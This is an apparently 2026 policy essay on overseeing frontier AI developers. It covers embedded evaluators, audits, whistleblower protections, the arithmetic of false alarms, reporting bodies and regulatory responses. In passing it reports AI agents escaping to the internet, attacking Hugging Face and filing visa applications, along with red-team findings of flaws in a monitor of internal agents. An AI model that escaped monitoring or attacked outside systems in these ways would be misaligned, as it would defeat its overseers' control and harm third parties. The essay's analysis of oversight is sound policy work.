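On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team has six members, with desks, company hardware and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it could presumably still redact most of the supporting evidence, as it did in November.

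Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Avoiding such dependence is hard because a consulting firm may hope to win other work from an AI developer, and METR needs access to the models it studies.

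The announcement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is a useful public commitment, but a company could keep it by inviting in a sympathetic firm for a week. Without an agreed minimum of access, it mainly helps staff who already wanted evaluators argue against colleagues who didn't.

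Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits don't start until 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about 12 times longer in January 2028 than in December 2026. Annual audits would suit questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety framework, but they would not be useful for noticing a new model.

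Cotra raises a more basic problem with audits, which is that auditors check claims against a standard, and AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to check. She would rather send in investigators to produce new evidence, much as scientists do. The argument over the factor of two partly supports her. Anthropic's threshold was about as precise as such claims get, yet a skilled team that spent eleven weeks on the subject with private data could still only answer "plausible".

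But an auditor could verify simpler things today, such as whether staff started using a model before its tests ended, what share of agents' activity the company's monitors covered, and whether the company told the regulator about every model that most employees can use. The auditor could find all of this in the company's records, without needing a theory of how AI might escape human control.

Investigators can also test safeguards by attacking them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research did this inside OpenAI for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents until 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems. METR hasn't verified the patches, which is a good reason to repeat such evaluations.

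Internal auditors, employees who check whether colleagues follow the company's rules, could do some of this work all year. They usually report to a committee of directors instead of to the managers they are checking. They don't need a redaction agreement, and they know where the records are. But the directors decide how to respond to what they find. Credit Suisse's credit staff saw the danger in Archegos and lost the argument to people who wanted to keep the client. Internal audit makes a company's reports more accurate, but it can't replace someone who is free to take a warning outside the company.

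Even outsiders with a formal role may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Reporting to the public or to a regulator

METR's team reports mainly to the public. A resident bank examiner, by contrast, works for the government and keeps almost everything confidential. The difference affects what an evaluator can put in the report and what happens after it:

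| | Evaluator who reports to the public | Evaluator who reports to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the report | Whatever the company agrees to release | Potentially everything, including trade secrets |
| Who can check the reasoning | Any scientist, as far as the evidence allows | Only officials, who may lack the expertise |
| What can follow | Press coverage and pressure from investors or politicians | Questions, an inspection or an order, if the law allows one |
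| How it fails | Readers have to take the conclusion on trust | Officials ignore the warning and nobody finds out |

The case for a regulator is strong for AI R&D acceleration, because Anthropic won't show its rivals the evidence that METR found most informative, and a regulator isn't a rival. None of the state laws requires a company to send officials the unredacted version of such an assessment. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it and endorses a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could work once, but it is a clumsy way to get data that go out of date within months.

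Publication still has advantages over a confidential channel. Within days of METR's assessment, outsiders were proposing other explanations for the trend and working out from its chart how far ahead the internal models were. No regulator's staff would have produced so much criticism so quickly. The supervision of SVB also showed that a confidential warning can go without action for a long time.

Evaluators could give a regulator the full assessment on the day they finish it and publish a redacted version later, with a note on what is missing. The regulator could then tell the public whether the withheld evidence supports the published conclusion, which would at least give readers a second opinion from someone who had seen that evidence.

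### The price of access by consent

METR's access depended on Anthropic's permission. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, which a regulator with legal powers could have insisted on. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a bad result. But the check would have tested one of the more useful signs of company distress, and the public has only Anthropic's own estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research computing in one week of July.

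Consent also affects what an evaluator is willing to write. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Its terms vary between projects. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic to publish. Readers can't tell which words came from METR and which came from Anthropic. METR had a much better arrangement in November, when it had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

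Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because evaluators and developers want to hire the same few people. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, which is about as much as an organisation can do after the fact. A rule against taking such a job for a year or two would be a stronger safeguard, but it would make evaluators harder to recruit, since anyone good enough to assess a frontier developer could work for one.

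The shortage of evaluators goes beyond one team. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and is partnering with the UK's AI Security Institute. If METR misses a risk, the companies and the governments that oversee them may miss it too. Placing six evaluators at each of six developers would take only 36 people, but even that many would be hard to hire.

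Evaluators with broad access are also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near misses. As evaluators start to hold data on unreleased models, a similar mistake could do far more harm. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the data on the developer's computers, but the developer can then see what they look at.

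On balance, the access has been worthwhile. METR's presence at Anthropic produced a number, a range and a correction to a public statement, none of which a reporting law would have brought out. But the arrangement depends on the company being willing, and the developer that most needs examining may refuse. The law should therefore require access and let a regulator choose or approve the evaluators. Companies could pay for them through a common fund, so that no evaluator's income depends on pleasing the company it examines.

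Even a legal right of entry wouldn't make staff talk freely. METR learned about skipped experiments and the effect of hiring because researchers chose to tell it. Such conversations can be risky for employees. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October suggested as much when describing a dispute over how to communicate with METR.

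## Warnings from employees

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. The company's leaders didn't know, so they couldn't have reported it, but anyone on the team could have explained it to an official in an afternoon.

Employees often know things that standard reporting forms don't cover. An engineer may distrust a good test score because she knows a colleague set up the test in a hurry. A safety team may remember a test it planned and then dropped, whereas a report usually lists only the tests the company finished. Staff also hear why a launch date moved. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," said Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

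Employees can also compare what a company tells the public with what its leaders say in private. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear to colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Anthropic's August risk report is a milder case, with a confident public sentence and a less certain private one.

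But an employee sees only part of a company. Someone upset about a dropped test may not know that another team ran a better one.

### Whom the law protects

As Kodama and Chen explain, California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protections to California-based employees responsible for assessing or managing risk. A developer may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, not proof. The law lets them report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. Oddly, this list omits Cal OES, the office that receives the companies' own reports.

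An older California labour law protects other employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of any statute. A developer violates SB 53 if it makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or ignores its published safety policy, so a programmer with no safety role could report either.

| | SB 53 | California's general labour law | EU Code of Practice | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
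| Who has protection | California employees who assess or manage risk | Any California employee | Anyone who learned the information through work for a company that signed | Employees, plus contractors in one version |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law | Systemic risks from the company's models | A "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody broke a law |
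| Whom they can tell outside the company | The attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | The competent authorities, such as the European AI Office | Government bodies |

SB 53 also requires large developers to let risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to send them monthly updates on the investigation. Anonymity offers less protection when only a few people knew the reported fact, because managers can guess who reported it.

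Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against employees who report concerns. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law were also due to gain enforceable protection under the Whistleblowing Directive in August 2026, but researchers with American contracts have only the company's promise. The EU's AI Office takes reports through an online tool.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch described three proposals in August 2026 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so the amendment gave the protections their best chance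 of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, also includes whistleblower provisions. Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft from two House members would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its wording, the draft might remove SB 53's protections.

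### Contractors, trade secrets and lawful danger

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protections cover employees, so they probably exclude contractors hired to attack a developer's models and embedded evaluators, who work for somebody else. Both are among the people most likely to notice a bad test. The amendment to the defence bill would extend protection to contractors.

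Trade secrets are a second difficulty, because nearly any useful warning about an unreleased model contains them. SB 53 stops a developer from using a confidentiality agreement to block a protected report to the attorney general. It doesn't protect someone who gives the same information to a reporter or an outside evaluator. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

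Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law, but most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 requires a danger that meets its definition of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape and told the government. In late May, an OpenAI employee who had seen some agents using a message board would have struggled to argue that the danger was large enough to meet SB 53's definition. The standard in Grassley's bill suits early warnings much better, and federal employees have used it for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe first.

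Companies have also used money to keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, though he had little help from the law.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* cited reports that some of the allegedly shared material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded publicly.

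*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of why the three were fired. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

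Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who annoy it. OpenAI hasn't published the rule or described the material, so outsiders can't tell how far either side is right.

The researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Their former colleagues know that three people lost their jobs and that contact with METR was somehow involved, but they may not know what the three did wrong, so the safest response for them is to tell METR less. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff can tell an evaluator.

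SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. If lawmakers want evaluators inside companies to hear the truth, they should extend the law's protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI also went unresolved. The company fired a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" (CNN, 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal). Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff notice this.

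### The resignations of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that his concerns came from seeing first-hand how fast AI systems were improving (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), it was new for important staff still at Anthropic to agree publicly.

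Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, and Josh Engels was leaving Google DeepMind. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both researchers were going into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

Benton's main complaint in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) is about secrecy. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems, or set off a runaway acceleration in AI research, "without the public ever knowing". He doubts that politicians will agree to restrain AI while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wants companies to disclose more about how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also calls for stricter reporting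 of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them.

These are sensible requests, and Benton had seen from the inside what outsiders were missing. He was also about to join an organisation that carries out such checks, though it seems more likely that his views led him to the job than that the job shaped his views. According to Mills, Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which makes a financial motive hard to believe and shows that he was sincere. He could still be wrong about when a technology will become dangerous.

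The September statements were too general for a regulator to act on. Benton's post doesn't identify a dangerous unreleased model, a failed test or a date. He may have had no such facts to report, or no lawful way to publish them. The statements did have a political effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown.

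### What whistleblowers achieve in finance

Employees uncover a good deal of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases not revealed by the companies' own management, employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The study can't show how many frauds went unexposed.

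In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking up. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards.

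The Dodd-Frank Act also added whistleblower rewards to securities law. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year, according to its annual report to Congress, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people. Most tips lead to no award, though these figures don't give a success rate because awards come years after the tips.

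An AI authority would probably receive far fewer tips, but the SEC's rewards would be harder to copy. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to qualify for an award under the SEC's rules. Even if it qualified, a 30 percent award would be $300,000, about a seventh of what Kokotajlo risked. If the danger is legal, there is no fine to share. A fixed payment for information that leads to a confirmed safety problem would not depend on a fine, though it might tempt someone to leave a problem unfixed so they could report it.

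Anthropic's staff can already use the SEC's whistleblower programme if the company misleads investors about safety. The programme doesn't help someone whose employer has described a danger accurately and continued the work anyway.

### How much weight to give a warning

An employee's tip can arrive months before a quarterly report and name the exact model, test and date, which makes the tip easier to check. If an employee writes that a company cancelled a biological test on 3 March, an official can ask for the test schedule and the messages from that week. The official would not know which records to request if the employee wrote only that the company was reckless. Regulators should therefore use tips mainly to decide where to look.

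Employees who speak up are not a random sample of staff. Speaking up is easier for people with strong fears, savings or another job lined up than for a new employee whose visa depends on the company. A developer's staff may stay silent because all is well, because they are frightened, or because they have a lot of unvested shares to lose. The same problem affects press reports based on anonymous staff, such as the Axios story of November.

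Some warnings come from people who have a grievance or want to please a new employer. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for favouring "shiny products" as he left in 2024, then joined its rival Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). His move doesn't make the criticism false. Even a bitter employee can have a genuine document, so an authority should spend less time on motives and more on checking whether the company's records match the claim.

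### Staff turnover

A regulator could also count departures, which doesn't require anyone to speak up. But most departures have little to do with safety. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI in June 2026 and, two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. These moves showed how fiercely companies compete for researchers. In February an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans, which have no obvious bearing on whether its models are dangerous.

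Safety teams are also small enough for chance to produce alarming clusters. Suppose a team of 30 normally loses 15 percent of its members a year, or 1.125 a quarter on average. If people leave independently, the chance of three or more departures in a quarter is

1 − e^(−1.125) × (1 + 1.125 + 1.125² ÷ 2) ≈ 10%

If each of six companies has a 10% chance of losing three safety researchers in a quarter through ordinary turnover, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^6, or nearly half. An authority that investigated every time this happened would be investigating ordinary turnover about twice a year.

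Staff turnover can be a misleading warning sign. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, so their next jobs may not become public until long after the trouble that made them leave. Valuable shares also keep unhappy employees from leaving. At a newly listed company such as Anthropic, many may leave once they can sell their shares, whatever they think of its safety work.

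Comparing departure rates within one company would remove some of this noise. If safety researchers leave at three times the rate of other researchers for several quarters, general competition for talent is a poor explanation. Where they go also matters, because someone who takes a large pay cut to work at a nonprofit probably didn't leave for the money. Developers could report departure rates and destinations confidentially with very little effort.

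The authority should then interview every departing member of a safety or security team in confidence, which would probably mean a few dozen interviews a year across the industry. Because everyone leaving those teams would be interviewed, agreeing to talk wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The law would have to let them tell the interviewer about trade secrets and about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, which SB 53 only partly does.

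## How a regulator would turn reports into a warning

When danger is rare, even a good warning sign appears mostly at safe companies. A regulator that interviewed every departing safety researcher would hear many complaints, most of them about companies where nothing dangerous was happening. Test scores, compute reports and incident counts have the same problem.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

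Suppose that danger arises in 2 percent of company-quarters, where a company-quarter is one developer over three months. Suppose also that some sign, such as an unexplained jump in computing, appears in 80 percent of the dangerous quarters and 10 percent of the safe ones. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Out of 1,000 company-quarters, 20 would be dangerous, and 16 of those would show the sign. So would 98 of the 980 safe ones. The chance that a company showing the sign is dangerous is therefore

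16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

That is seven times the starting chance, but six alarms out of seven are still false.

Now add a second sign, equally good and independent of the first. It appears in 80 percent of the 16 dangerous cases and 10 percent of the 98 safe ones:

12.8 ÷ (12.8 + 9.8) ≈ 57%

A third such sign would raise the chance to 91 percent. These results also depend on the starting figure. If danger arose in 10 percent of company-quarters instead of 2 percent, one sign would mean a 47 percent chance of danger and two would mean 88 percent. After the summer of 2026, an official could reasonably argue for a starting figure above 2 percent.

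Six developers produce 24 company-quarters a year, so the same inputs give a rough idea of the workload:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous quarters caught | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 80% | 2.4 | 14% |
| Either of two independent signs | 96% | 4.5 | 9% |
| Both signs together | 64% | 0.2 | 57% |

Waiting for both signs eliminates nearly all false alarms but misses more than a third of the real dangers. A regulator can instead ask questions when it sees either sign and take expensive steps only when it sees both. Four or five unnecessary inquiries a year would be a small burden with so few companies to watch.

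### Two signs from the same source

The jump from 14 to 57 percent depends on independence, which here means that a false alarm on one sign doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. Two figures in the same self-report usually fail that test. Say a developer reports a high score on a hacking benchmark and a high success rate in its own hacking exercises. If the same engineers ran both with the same faulty grading software, both figures are wrong together. Suppose that the second sign follows the first at 80 percent of the safe companies and 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Then

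(16 × 0.9) ÷ (16 × 0.9 + 98 × 0.8) ≈ 16%

The official has read twice as many figures and learned almost nothing.

A regulator learns just as little from reassuring figures that come from one source. CDT, an American civil liberties group, advised a California working group in 2025 that outsiders can't assume a developer's own tests are rigorous, even if the developer ran them in good faith. It gave the example of a mathematics benchmark on which Epoch AI's result for OpenAI's o3-mini differed substantially from OpenAI's own. CDT also thought a one-word rating such as "low" or "medium" was little use by itself, and wanted enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat the tests.

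A regulator should therefore collect signs that could be misleading for different reasons, and check them against each other. It can compare declared training runs with a cloud company's chip records, or a departing researcher's account with the schedule of tests. Suppose a developer declares no large run just after its cloud supplier has provided it with 100,000 chips. That mismatch is itself a warning sign, and the developer can't remove it by making its report more reassuring.

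Reports that look separate may come from the same source. If a newspaper reports that a model has escaped, a senator, a rival company and three employees may all contact an official after reading the article. The official then has five messages but only one sign of an escape, so officials should record where each piece of information began as well as who delivered it.

### Who should see what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a scheme for routing reports among government, industry and outside experts. It sorts the information into three categories:

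| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training techniques, how people use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers, outside experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, audits | Government, other developers, outside experts |

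Other developers receive information only if they also contribute it. This rule gives them a reason to join and stops a company from reading its rivals' warnings while withholding its own. Outside experts from universities and civil society read the reports and advise officials on what to ask for, especially in fields where the government has few specialists.

The scheme could do more for early warning than its designers mention. Sharing a report with more people adds no evidence by itself, but another developer that reads it can run the same test on its own model. If that model shows the same skill, the regulator has a second warning sign, from a company with different engineers and software.

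The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 are a hard case for the reporting scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose. Their appendix of cybersecurity examples lists evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems under risks and harms, so rivals and outside academics would receive it along with the government. Sharing a report that included the method would have been a bad idea. An alert that named only the kind of weakness would have been much safer, and might have prompted other developers to restrict similar models. Kolt and colleagues do allow a company to send dangerous findings to only some government bodies, and the same restraint should apply outside government.

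The paper also suggests removing a company's name from reports sent to its rivals but keeping it in those sent to officials. It acknowledges that rivals might guess the name from the tests involved. They usually would, because there are only about six frontier developers.

One of the more original proposals is a bond that each developer pays when it joins the scheme and gets back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. Suppose the bond were $100 million and the regulator returned $5 million a quarter. A company that stopped reporting after a year would forfeit the remaining $80 million, which is 80 times California's maximum fine, and the regulator would already hold the money. Someone would still have to judge good faith, and a company that reported on time but vaguely might get everything back.

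### The bodies that would receive reports

Kolt and colleagues think a government body that receives reports needs enough security to protect the information, enough technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. None of the four main candidates clearly meets all these requirements.

| Body | Can it demand information? | Secrecy | Can it share? |
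|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | It receives what SB 53 requires, but has no general power to ask for more | Summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from the public records law | Incident and employee reports, yes; the summaries, unclear |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority | With other federal agencies |
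| European AI Office | Yes, and it can evaluate models itself | It must protect trade secrets | With national authorities, and with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No, it tests what companies let it test | Freedom-of-information law has exemptions for commercial secrets | As its agreements with companies allow |

Cal OES gets regular reports on internal models, but it mostly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes. It also can't punish a company that misleads it, because only the state's attorney general can sue under SB 53. An official who suspects that a report is false must therefore persuade the attorney general's office to act.

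CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. That gives it access to good scientists but no experience of enforcing rules. Staffing is a problem across the federal government. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up.

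The European office is the strongest of the four on paper. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which is closer to a formal warning than anything in the American state laws. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they were responsible for the whole AI Act. It is also unsettled how far the Act covers a model that a company never releases.

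AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and probably knows more about testing models than the other three. But if it found something alarming, it could only ask the company to respond. Together, the four bodies have most of what a good regulator needs, but the skill is mainly in London and the legal power in Brussels, while most of the developers are in California.

### The federal government's newer channels

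Since the summer, the US government has been adding recipients for information from developers, mostly to serve the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers to give government agencies, and some trusted private partners, 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA decides which models count and must maintain a classified system for benchmarking them. The access is voluntary and depends on a planned release, so the 30 days would never begin for a model that a company meant to keep to itself.

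The detailed framework has a related gap. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), in September it had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this pre-release period.

The reporting process that defence official Emil Michael is designing for the White House's Super Intelligence Force should give the government early warnings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists breaches, hacks and jailbreaks among the things it should cover. A form limited to incidents like these would give a company no place to report that its model had quietly become able to do something terrible, or that its security team had just resigned. Michael's department also wants to use frontier models, so it has a conflict of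 interest in judging whether one is too dangerous.

The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, it commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. For now, the companies' cooperation rests largely on the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it.

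### What happens after a warning

At a 14 percent chance of danger, an inspection that would reliably find and stop the danger is worth making if the harm it would prevent is more than about seven times its cost, since 1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7. Blocking training needs much stronger evidence, because even at a 57 percent chance of danger, the authority would be stopping a safe company more than four times in ten.

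| Response | When to use it | Who could impose it in December 2026 | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a deadline | After one sign | The EU, and the US Federal Trade Commission where consumers are affected | A few days of staff time |
| Inspection or outside tests | After one strong sign, a poor answer or two signs | The EU; elsewhere mostly with the company's consent | Weeks of work and some exposure of secrets |
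| Fine | After proof that the company broke a rule | The EU and state attorneys general | Legal costs and a damaged reputation |
| Block on release or training | After several independent signs | The EU can restrict a model on its market; no US authority has a clear power to stop training | Months of delay while rivals carry on |

The less disruptive responses also produce evidence for deciding whether to use the more disruptive ones. An official who asks why a biological test disappeared from the schedule may get a convincing answer within a day. If the company stalls instead, the delay is a further warning sign. Fines, by contrast, punish a company for what it has done but don't make a dangerous model any safer.

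Each step also needs a date by which the authority must either act or record why it didn't. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had warnings more than a year before the bank failed, but they were still drafting an agreement when it did.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The clearest recent example of a regulator using an existing power comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency can use the answers to decide whether to sue. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety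 incidents*, dates the start of the investigation to the summer.

Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC can compel frontier developers to hand over safety documents without waiting for Congress, but its power is limited. It acts against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and an internal model has no consumers. The agency would probably have to argue that the company misled its customers about its safety practices in general, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it before seeking a fine. The document demands may well establish what went wrong,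 but they came too late to be a warning, since they went out 85 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Subpoenas may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Anthropic itself told the government about the model that filed visa applications, and the subpoena arrived the same month. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that orders companies to report incidents immediately, so a developer's lawyers will see that one of the people demanding its reports also runs an agency that is investigating it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that account is accurate, the task force has the right idea, but a company can't rely on its recommendation in court as it could on a statute.

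### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei proposed much stronger powers on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of frontier development. The plan would let the government block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

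The speed limit would help with the timing problem. If questions take a week and an inspection takes two, a regulator needs about three weeks between hearing of a new model and the day the company starts using it to build the next. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be more than enough. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's voluntary wait at 14 days, which would be about a week too short.

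*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Patriot Post, also asks who would benefit most from the rules.

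The suspicion doesn't only come from people who dislike regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) calls an unregulated race for market share a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

Regulatory capture could happen in two ways. The first is that rules cost so much that only large companies can comply. Reporting duties are unlikely to have this effect, because the Commerce Department's abandoned compute rule would have taken each company little time, and the state laws put their main duties on large developers. The second is more worrying: an official could use a power to block training to stop rivals from overtaking today's leader. A required wait that applied only to models much stronger than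 their predecessors might have the opposite effect, because the leader would normally have to wait first, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime.

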